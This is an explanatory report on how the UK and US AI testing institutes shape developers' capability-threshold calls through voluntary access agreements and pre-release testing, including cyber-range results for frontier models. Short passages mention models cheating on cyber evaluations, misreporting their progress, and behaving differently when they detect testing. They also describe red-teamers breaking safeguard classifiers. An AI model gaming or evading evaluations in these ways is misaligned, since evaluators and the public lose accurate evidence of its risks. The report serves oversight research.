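# How government AI institutes influence developers' capability thresholds without legal powers

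## The two institutes and the decisions developers make

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before public release. Neither is a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers give them access to models under voluntary agreements and decide for themselves how to respond to the results.

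Developers make those decisions under rules they write themselves. A developer's safety framework is a published policy that names the capabilities it considers dangerous and commits it to certain steps once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold call is the developer's decision that a particular model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or may have. No British or American statute gives either institute a formal say in that call, so any influence they have must come through what they find and whom they tell.

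### Two small bodies with no hold over companies

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside its science and technology department, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. According to progress reports on its blog, the institute hired 23 researchers and began testing unreleased models between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had grown to more than 30 people by May. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, also in 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The two institutes signed a partnership in April 2024. That November and December, they published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

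The American institute has since changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The Commerce Department kept it within NIST, and its work changed less than the announcement suggested. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the center was still working on the same cyber, biological and chemical risks and had completed more than 40 assessments.

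NIST now lists the center as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This third name almost certainly comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which Yadav described in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. The president told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST edited its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the next day, presumably to give it that title. UK AISI was using the center's new name by 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). NIST has not dated the center's change of name, so it can only be placed between 29 September and 12 October. Nearly all the center's published work on models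 carries the older name, CAISI, so that name is still the easier one for following its work.

NIST tasks the center with unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also tasks the center with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the center would be an odd choice to enforce rules on developers.

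The US center is also poorly funded and unsettled. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted four days in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. A Reuters item that CNA ran as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* said three senior officials were moving there, but it relied on one White House official who spoke to The Information.

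By August, when Congress began to ask about the change, the center had stopped releasing reports on how particular models performed. It continued to issue guidance, so AP's statement that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. In October it helped to issue ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which Executive Gov summarised in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the help that a model adds to what a person could do without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Without the center's reports on models, its influence can be harder to trace, because outsiders may learn of a test only if the developer chooses to mention it.

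Neither institute has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model, publish a finding, revise a threshold decision or hold back a release, and neither has much legal security of its own. In March 2025 Hersey noted in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that no regulation required developers to share unreleased models with UK AISI. In October 2026 its access still rested on voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Congress has never written CAISI into law, although some members have drafted bills to do so, and an administration can therefore rename or shrink it more or less at will. Even the October practices, under which a developer would notify the government of an incident, are voluntary.

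### From a threshold to a release

Developers make a long series of decisions about a model, and judging whether it has reached a capability threshold comes in the middle. A government institute's findings can influence nearly all of these decisions, though to very different degrees.

The developer first has to write its thresholds down. Governments were pushing for this before either institute had produced results. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, and at the Seoul summit of May 2024 sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve companies that had done so. UK AISI also held an invitation-only conference, announced in September 2024,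 on how to design such frameworks. These government efforts probably explain why some companies have frameworks at all. The earliest appeared in September 2023, so close to the British campaign that it is hard to separate the effect of government pressure from the companies' own initiative. Each company still chose the wording of its thresholds.

OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each domain it tracks, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A High model could make an existing route to severe harm markedly easier, for example by helping someone with basic training produce a known biological threat. A Critical model could open a new route to severe harm. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

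Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could seriously help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 if it could seriously help people develop novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic's older documents used AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), which were sets of safeguards that a model needed once it passed a given threshold. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for each domain, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, so that its tests give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

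Deciding whether a model has reached one of these levels takes judgment, because none of them is defined as a test score. If a test shows that a model completes six simulated attacks out of ten, somebody still has to decide whether that amounts to making a real attack markedly easier. Outside experts can influence that decision, but the developer has just as much room to disagree with them.

The developer then runs its own tests, and an institute may run others on the same model. UK AISI argues that state evaluators can bring national-security expertise that others lack. They can also keep their questions private. Scale AI worked with the American center to build DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. In *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive told FedScoop that models come to "overfit" to widely circulated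 tests. A developer can therefore learn something from an institute's results that its own tests would miss, however carefully it ran them.

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given up too early. The weight of a poor score therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do. Early in 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets, which let a model work for much longer, to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. That summer, UK AISI reported that the limit on computing affects both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Refusals can also hide ability, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) noted in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

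A government test is therefore most likely to change a developer's decision when it finds more than the developer did. If an institute gets a model to do something that the developer's staff could not, the developer's estimate was too low, and the main question left is whether the task matters. If the institute also fails, the developer learns only that one more team tried, perhaps for a week and with fewer tools.

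The developer then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and turns to its safeguards, such as refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and limits on access. Judging the safeguards is a separate step, since a model can be over a threshold and still be released if they are good enough. Outside evidence can inform both decisions. UK AISI's specialists attack these safeguards and pass on the weaknesses they find, as described in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI has also published principles for evaluating safeguards, with a template for developers to fill in, so it can influence how developers test safeguards as well as how they respond to a particular result.

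Public release is no longer the only decision that depends on a safety review. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's own safety standards. Staged review also creates a timing problem for the institutes. A test just before public release can inform only the last review, and by then OpenAI's employees may already have been using the model for practical work. UK AISI observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

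### Four grades of influence

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, UK AISI's findings feed into daily dealings with companies and help them "make risk-aware deployment decisions". That could mean anything from emailing a company to persuading it to shelve a model. Four grades describe the effect of the testing more precisely. They rely mainly on the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, threshold decisions and safeguards.

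| Grade | What it means | What the public record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | An institute tested the model, and no published reason for the call refers to a finding | Silence, or a bare mention that testing took place |
| Confirmation | The developer had already made its call, and the institute's result agreed with it | A government result beside a call that the developer's own tests already supported |
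| Stated input | The developer gives the result as one of its reasons | A system card that ties the finding to the call |
| Changed call | The call would have come out differently without the institute's result | A different provisional call from before the result, or an account from someone who took part |

Suppose a developer's staff conclude that a model falls short of High in cybersecurity. UK AISI then gets the same model to complete an attack that the staff had never seen it finish, and the developer moves the model up to High. This counts as a changed call, provided the staff weren't already about to move it up. If they had already chosen High as a precaution, the finding confirms their decision, even if the system card thanks the institute. A call can also change downwards, when an outside result persuades a developer that its initial concern was mistaken.

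The proviso makes it hard to prove that an institute changed a developer's decision. A system card is published after the company has settled its internal debate, so a decision that an institute overturned can look exactly like one that nobody disputed. The best public evidence would be a dated draft or memo recording the earlier decision, followed by the institute's result and a revised decision that cites it. Sworn testimony or an explicit admission by the developer would be nearly as strong. Timing alone is weak evidence, because developers keep running their own tests while the institutes run theirs. Comparing models that an institute tested with models that it did not is also weak evidence, because developers have a say in which models the institutes see.

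The public record probably understates the institutes' influence in some cases and overstates it in others. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, as Edwards reported, and a result from that testing could change a developer's decision without leaving any public trace. A developer also gains some credibility by naming a government tester among its sources, so the tester's input may have mattered less to the decision than the developer's published account suggests.

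If an institute breaks a safeguard classifier and the developer fixes it before release, the released model is safer, possibly much safer, but the developer's threshold decision changes only if the finding also changes its view of what the model can do. The institutes' influence is also limited when a developer already treats a model as High because it cannot rule that level out, since a test proving that the model is High would not change the decision.

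## What the agreements promise, and why developers might act on the results

Since November 2023, companies and governments have set out in writing a fair amount about letting the institutes test models, but very little about what a developer should do with the results. Much therefore depends on custom, which a developer will follow only while it has reasons to. Some of the texts are public, but for others only an announcement is.

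### Pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

The earliest text is a statement on testing that the British chair of the AI Safety Summit issued at Bletchley Park, England, on 2 November 2023. The UK government published it in full as *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, agreed that new frontier models should be assessed for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments took on a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries.

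The participants had expressed only a "shared ambition" to work together, so a company that skipped a test would not have broken any commitment. The UK government was therefore being generous when its press release described the arrangement as a move away from leaving companies alone to determine whether their models were safe. It also claimed a role mainly over models developed in Britain, although most of the models it wanted to test were American. The statement acknowledged that governments have responsibilities towards their citizens wherever a model is in use, but it did not give them a right of access on that basis.

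Six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which deal more directly with the decision about thresholds. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the list of signatories. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and to define them with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to consider results from outside evaluators when they assess a model, including results from their home governments, again "as appropriate".

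Under the Seoul commitments, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this is the United States. Google DeepMind was founded in London, but its parent company is Californian. UK AISI therefore has no special standing under the commitments with any of the three developers whose threshold decisions matter most here. It counts as an independent evaluator, or as a body that the US government might consider appropriate. Developers have given it access to their models anyway, so their reasons must lie largely outside the text.

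The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the documents, but the companies themselves judge whether they have kept it, since they will go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If an institute concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, a developer that disagreed could still release it without breaking its word. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments take part in assessing their models, which a company could do by stating that governments take no part.

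According to the UK government's press release from Seoul, companies were to take governments' input on thresholds before publishing their frameworks, which were due ahead of the Paris summit in early 2025. That gave governments their best chance to influence the wording, because once a framework is published, an institute mostly has to argue about how the developer applies it.

### Who decides under the companies' own frameworks

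Companies define their thresholds differently. In an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and noted that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most others did not. If an institute reran a benchmark and got a higher score, xAI would have less room to dispute the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds that describe what a model could help someone do, so an institute would also have to persuade them that the score is evidence of that capability.

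Earlier editions of those three companies' frameworks show how they have treated outside advice. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 provided for input from outside experts, but the chief executive and responsible scaling officer made the final decision. Anthropic also committed to notifying the US government if a model needed safeguards beyond ASL-2. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided. OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators when it thought a deployment warranted deeper testing and a suitable tester was available. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

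None of those editions gave a government institute a vote. Anthropic's notice and Google DeepMind's sharing of information come after the company has formed its own view of the model. A government told of a threshold decision at that stage can prepare for the consequences, but it has had no part in the decision.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Their texts do not appear to be public, so the main source is NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It says the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST did not explain what made a model major, how long before release the access would begin, or which version the institute would get. The institute planned to work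 with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not mention any duty for the companies to respond to that feedback.

CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. It disclosed this on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The revised agreements reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST has not said which terms changed, so it is unclear whether the companies gained anything, or gave anything up in return for a friendlier partner.

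According to the May announcement, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which implies that they don't always do so. Evaluators from across government may take part in the testing. The agreements also cover testing after release, and CAISI drafted them loosely so that it could respond quickly as models advance.

NIST also said that the government hopes the arrangement will lead to "voluntary product improvements", and that it wants to understand what the models can do and how American AI compares with that of other countries. Influencing developers' threshold decisions is therefore at most one of CAISI's aims, and CAISI could consider a test successful if it informed officials, even if the developer changed nothing.

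### The British memoranda

Britain has published three memoranda of understanding between its science and technology department, which houses UK AISI, and individual developers. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and they mostly concern economic growth and public services.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed that February, has one paragraph on UK AISI. Anthropic will continue its research collaboration with the institute to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. The paragraph includes no terms on access to models. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in July, the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, for instance through a new programme for sharing technical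 information. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, agreeing in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months and to share information on signs of accelerating AI progress and on emerging security risks. This is the clearest promise of access in the three texts, although "priority" could mean access a day or a month before other testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum, which covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

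Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company will work with UK AISI on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. With CAISI and NIST, it will develop shared datasets and workflows for adversarial tests, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. If Microsoft adopts those methods for its own testing, the institutes could influence its judgments about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, even for models they never see.

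UK AISI was already testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before either company signed its memorandum. The working terms are presumably in narrower agreements that neither side has published, so the sparse public texts may understate what the institute receives, though not what it could enforce. An unpublished contract might bind a developer to a particular test it had already agreed to, but it could hardly force the developer to offer its next model.

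### A secret government threshold for hacking

In every arrangement so far, the developer sets the threshold for dangerous capability. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set its own threshold, for cyberattacks only, under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the president signed on 2 June.

Under the order, federal agencies build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.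 A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly disclaims authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

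The White House said it had finished the framework by its August deadline. The document is not public, and its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. An official would not say how the government would disclose results or when the scheme would take effect. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met administration officials to discuss it, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, as reported on 12 August in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

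An NSA designation has no formal effect on a developer's own decision about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI could learn that the government considers a model covered and still decide that it falls short of High in cybersecurity, since the two thresholds may be set at different levels. That decision would be awkward to defend to officials who had seen the results, but outsiders would not know there was anything to question. The secrecy does at least stop developers from tuning their models to the benchmark.

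### What custom adds, and where compulsion stops

The table compares the promises with what developers usually do. "Cannot compel" refers only to the two institutes, since courts and other regulators have their own powers.

| Matter | What the public texts and announcements promise | What is customary | What an institute cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Major new models" for CAISI in the 2024 agreements; "priority technical access" for UK AISI at Google DeepMind | Several leading developers offer models before release | Handover of any particular model |
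| Timing | Access before and after release; up to 30 days in the White House framework | The developer fits testing into its launch schedule | A start date or a minimum number of days |
| Model version | No public promise | Varies; CAISI has tested some models that remained unreleased | The exact version that customers will use |
| Reduced safeguards | No firm public promise | Developers "frequently" supply such versions to CAISI | A version without refusals or classifiers |
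| View of reasoning traces | Joint research between UK AISI and Google DeepMind on monitoring them; no promise of access during tests | No settled public custom | The model's full written reasoning |
| Internal deployment | At Seoul, companies agreed to assess risk "across the AI lifecycle"; no promise of a government test | Agreements concentrate on public release | A test before employees start using the model |
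| Response to findings | At Seoul, companies agreed to consider outside results "as appropriate" | Developers repair at least some of the flaws that testers report | A repair, or a different threshold call |
| Publication | At Seoul, companies agreed to be transparent, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Developers mention some government tests in system cards | The developer's disclosure of a finding |
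| Delay of release | At Seoul, companies agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds | The developer chooses the date | A delay of any length |

The details in the rows on model version, safeguards and reasoning largely determine how useful a result is. Suppose a developer supplies an early version and then trains the model for three more weeks. A low score on the early version is weak evidence about the finished model, and the developer can reasonably discount a high score too if it has added safeguards since.

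Reasoning traces can also help testers tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill, misread the instructions, or gave up when it detected that it was being tested. The traces can omit what actually drove the model's answer, but they still give testers more evidence than the final answer alone.

Internal deployment is the widest gap in the public agreements, because none of them provides for an institute to test a model before the company's own staff start using it.

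Customs can also lapse without an announcement. Developers have sometimes supplied models late or withheld them, and those episodes are the best evidence of how strong the customs are.

### Why a developer might listen anyway

A developer's best reason to listen to government testers is that they may know something it doesn't. Microsoft wrote that tests for national-security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft had just signed agreements with both institutes and had reason to flatter them, but the claim is plausible because CAISI can draw on a task force with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

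If a model explains how to make a dangerous chemical, a company chemist can check most of the steps against the open literature. A government specialist may know from classified work that one published step fails in practice and that the model has corrected it, which makes the answer look far more serious. But the specialist may not be allowed to explain why. If the developer's staff lack security clearances, they get the warning without the evidence behind it and have to decide how far to trust the specialist.

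Companies do act on some of what the institutes tell them. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of concrete security improvements that followed CAISI's work with UK AISI. But fixing a flaw improves a developer's product, while declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold may bring extra costs and a delay. A developer's readiness to fix flaws is therefore only modest evidence that it would make such a declaration.

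Government contracts could add some pressure. Before the White House framework existed, TechTarget, a technology publisher, warned that companies with federal business might find that taking part was an "unofficial requirement". No public evidence yet shows that an agency has treated participation as a requirement. In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind's memorandum provides that participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for public work.

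Fear of legislation may have been an earlier motive for cooperating. When OpenAI signed its agreement with the American institute in August 2024, SB 1047, a safety bill with penalties, was awaiting the California governor's decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* treated as a dig at the bill. A voluntary agreement without penalties would have been an attractive alternative for a company facing such a bill. The post suggests that OpenAI signed for that reason, but doesn't prove it.

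Companies also have to consider that cooperation might bring regulation closer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the White House framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A test that companies have taken voluntarily for two years is much easier to write into law, since the government will already have the staff and the benchmarks. A developer might still prefer to help design the test rather than leave it to Congress.

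Public alarm seems to have mattered most in 2026. The Next Web attributed the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to pressure after the "Mythos crisis", the alarm over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as part of a change in attitude at the White House.

Most of these pressures do more to persuade a developer to take part than to influence its decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Legislators, customers and journalists can easily see whether a company has signed an agreement, but rarely whether it took a particular result into account. A company that wants to look responsible can therefore get much of the benefit by giving the institute a model to test and thanking it in the system card. The institute's expertise is the exception, because a finding that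 changes the developer's own view of the danger can affect the threshold decision even if nobody else hears of it.

### A worked example of secrecy

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an institute privately tells a developer that a model has crossed a threshold, though the developer's own staff had thought it fell short. Announcing that the model had crossed it would cost the developer $20 million in extra safeguards and lost sales. Ignoring the finding would cost nothing if it stayed private, but $200 million in lost customers and political goodwill if it became public.

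Let *p* be the chance that the finding becomes public. The expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × $200 million. Declaring the threshold costs $20 million, so it is cheaper when *p* is greater than 10%.

Suppose that the finding can become public in two ways. The institute, if free to publish, does so in 25% of such cases, and there is a separate 4% chance of a leak. The chance that neither happens is 0.75 × 0.96, or 72%, so *p* is 28%. Ignoring the finding then has an expected cost of $56 million, so the developer declares the threshold reached.

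A confidentiality agreement stops the institute from publishing the finding, so it can become public only through a leak. The chance of exposure, *p*, falls to 4%, and the expected cost of ignoring the finding falls to $8 million. The developer now saves $12 million by doing nothing, although the model is just as dangerous as before. With *p* at 4%, exposure would have to cost more than $500 million for embarrassment alone to make declaring the threshold reached worthwhile.

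The calculation so far includes only the cost to the developer of being found out. If the finding is correct, misuse of the model could also cost the company a great deal. Suppose the institute persuades the developer that ignoring the finding carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing it $1.5 billion, and that the extra safeguards would remove that risk. This adds $15 million to the expected cost of doing nothing, bringing the total to $23 million with the $8 million from a possible leak. The developer then declares the threshold reached even under confidentiality.

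An institute that cannot publish can therefore still change a decision if the developer believes the result, which makes good elicitation and credible experts important. An institute that can publish can also pressure developers, even those that remain unconvinced. CAISI probably gave up some of its ability to do this when it stopped releasing reports on particular models.

In practice, companies don't know these probabilities, and the people deciding may care about the danger for reasons unrelated to cost.

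### Does dependence on goodwill soften the findings?

An institute that tests models by invitation has a reason to keep developers happy. A developer that dislikes a report can send its next model a week later, leave the safeguards on, or send nothing, without breaking a legal duty. Testers who know this might describe a worrying result more gently or agree to leave it out of a public summary, perhaps without noticing that they are doing so.

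The British department has interests in these companies beyond access. The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI covers both the company's work with UK AISI and its possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres built. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind covers a version of the Gemini models for government departments. That memorandum rules out activities that could create a conflict of interest in procurement, but contains nothing similar about safety findings. A minister hoping for investment from a company might not welcome a public dispute between that company and the department's own institute. CAISI has a similar double role, since NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government for testing commercial AI.

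No public document shows that either institute has softened a finding. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders could not tell a softened finding from one that was mild to begin with. Under the White House framework, the scores are secret and the disclosure rules are unsettled. The Next Web observed that the public has to trust both the companies and the government that the checks are real.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that it gets the institutes better evidence. A developer that expected every bad result to be published would probably hand over only finished models, with all their safeguards on, and say as little as possible about their weaknesses. If the results stay confidential, it can supply an unreleased version that doesn't refuse requests and tell the testers what worries its own staff. The Next Web also reports supporters' argument that a voluntary scheme running now may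 be worth more than a mandatory one that arrives years late.

The invented figures show how both sides can be right. In this example, which again leaves out the risk of misuse, the developer sees a 50% chance of an adverse finding and values the test's advice and credibility at $6 million. If the institute can publish, an adverse finding will lead the developer to declare the threshold at a cost of $20 million, so the test has an expected cost of $10 million and the developer declines it. Under confidentiality, the developer would ignore an adverse finding at an expected cost of $8 million, so the test has an expected cost of only $4 million and the developer accepts it. The institute gets access and learns what the model can do, but the developer's decision about the threshold doesn't change.

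An institute can solve this problem by making its test more valuable to the developer. If the test were worth $12 million, the developer would accept it despite the risk of publication, and would then act on an adverse result. An institute with rare expertise can therefore be more open than one whose tests a private company could repeat. This is a good reason to spend money on specialists, and a bad sign for CAISI, which has a small budget and frequent changes of director.

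The case for confidentiality also only partly answers the worry, because an institute could keep every result secret from the public and still tell the developer bluntly that its threshold call was wrong. Whether testers do so depends on how much they fear losing access to the next model. They have some protection because NIST has publicly named its partners, so a company that withdrew altogether would have to explain itself, though one that sent a single model late probably wouldn't.

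## What the institutes' tests measure and how a result bears on a threshold

A developer can easily dismiss a blunt warning from an institute if the test behind it was weak. To judge the test, the developer needs to know what task the testers set, which version of the model they used, how much effort they put into elicitation, how many times they ran the task and how often the model succeeded.

UK AISI mostly summarises the results of its pre-deployment tests as pass rates, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. One common version, Pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass rates don't show how a model solved the tasks, and two models with the same rate can differ in how often they misreport their progress. A bug in the testing software can make a capable model fail. Cheating can make a score too high, and in July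 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

In late 2024, the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These tests are now mostly of historical interest. No model completed an expert-level cyber task in UK AISI's tests before April 2025, so neither was likely to come near the more severe thresholds for hacking.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

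UK AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish.

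One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

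Anthropic then supplied a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The previously published result for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10.

By the end of the year UK AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, and two newer models could already solve it. The institute built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra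 in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The table adds a 95% interval to each result, calculated with the exact binomial method. It also includes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

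| Range | Model version | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
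| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed in three or more of ten runs only about 2.5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed in three or fewer about as rarely. Three successes in ten are therefore compatible with almost any true rate in that range, so the model might usually fail or usually succeed.

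The difference between the two Mythos checkpoints isn't statistically significant either. They had nine successes between them in 20 runs, and if they were equally capable, chance would split those nine at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint was probably still better, because it also finished UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one never did. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy is much clearer. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only three times, chance would produce the resulting gap less than 1% of the time.

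How much the wide intervals matter depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 50%. A developer worried about patient attackers with money for ten attempts could reasonably take 3 successes in 10 as seriously as 6 in 10. However, a real security team might notice the first failed attempt and block further ones.

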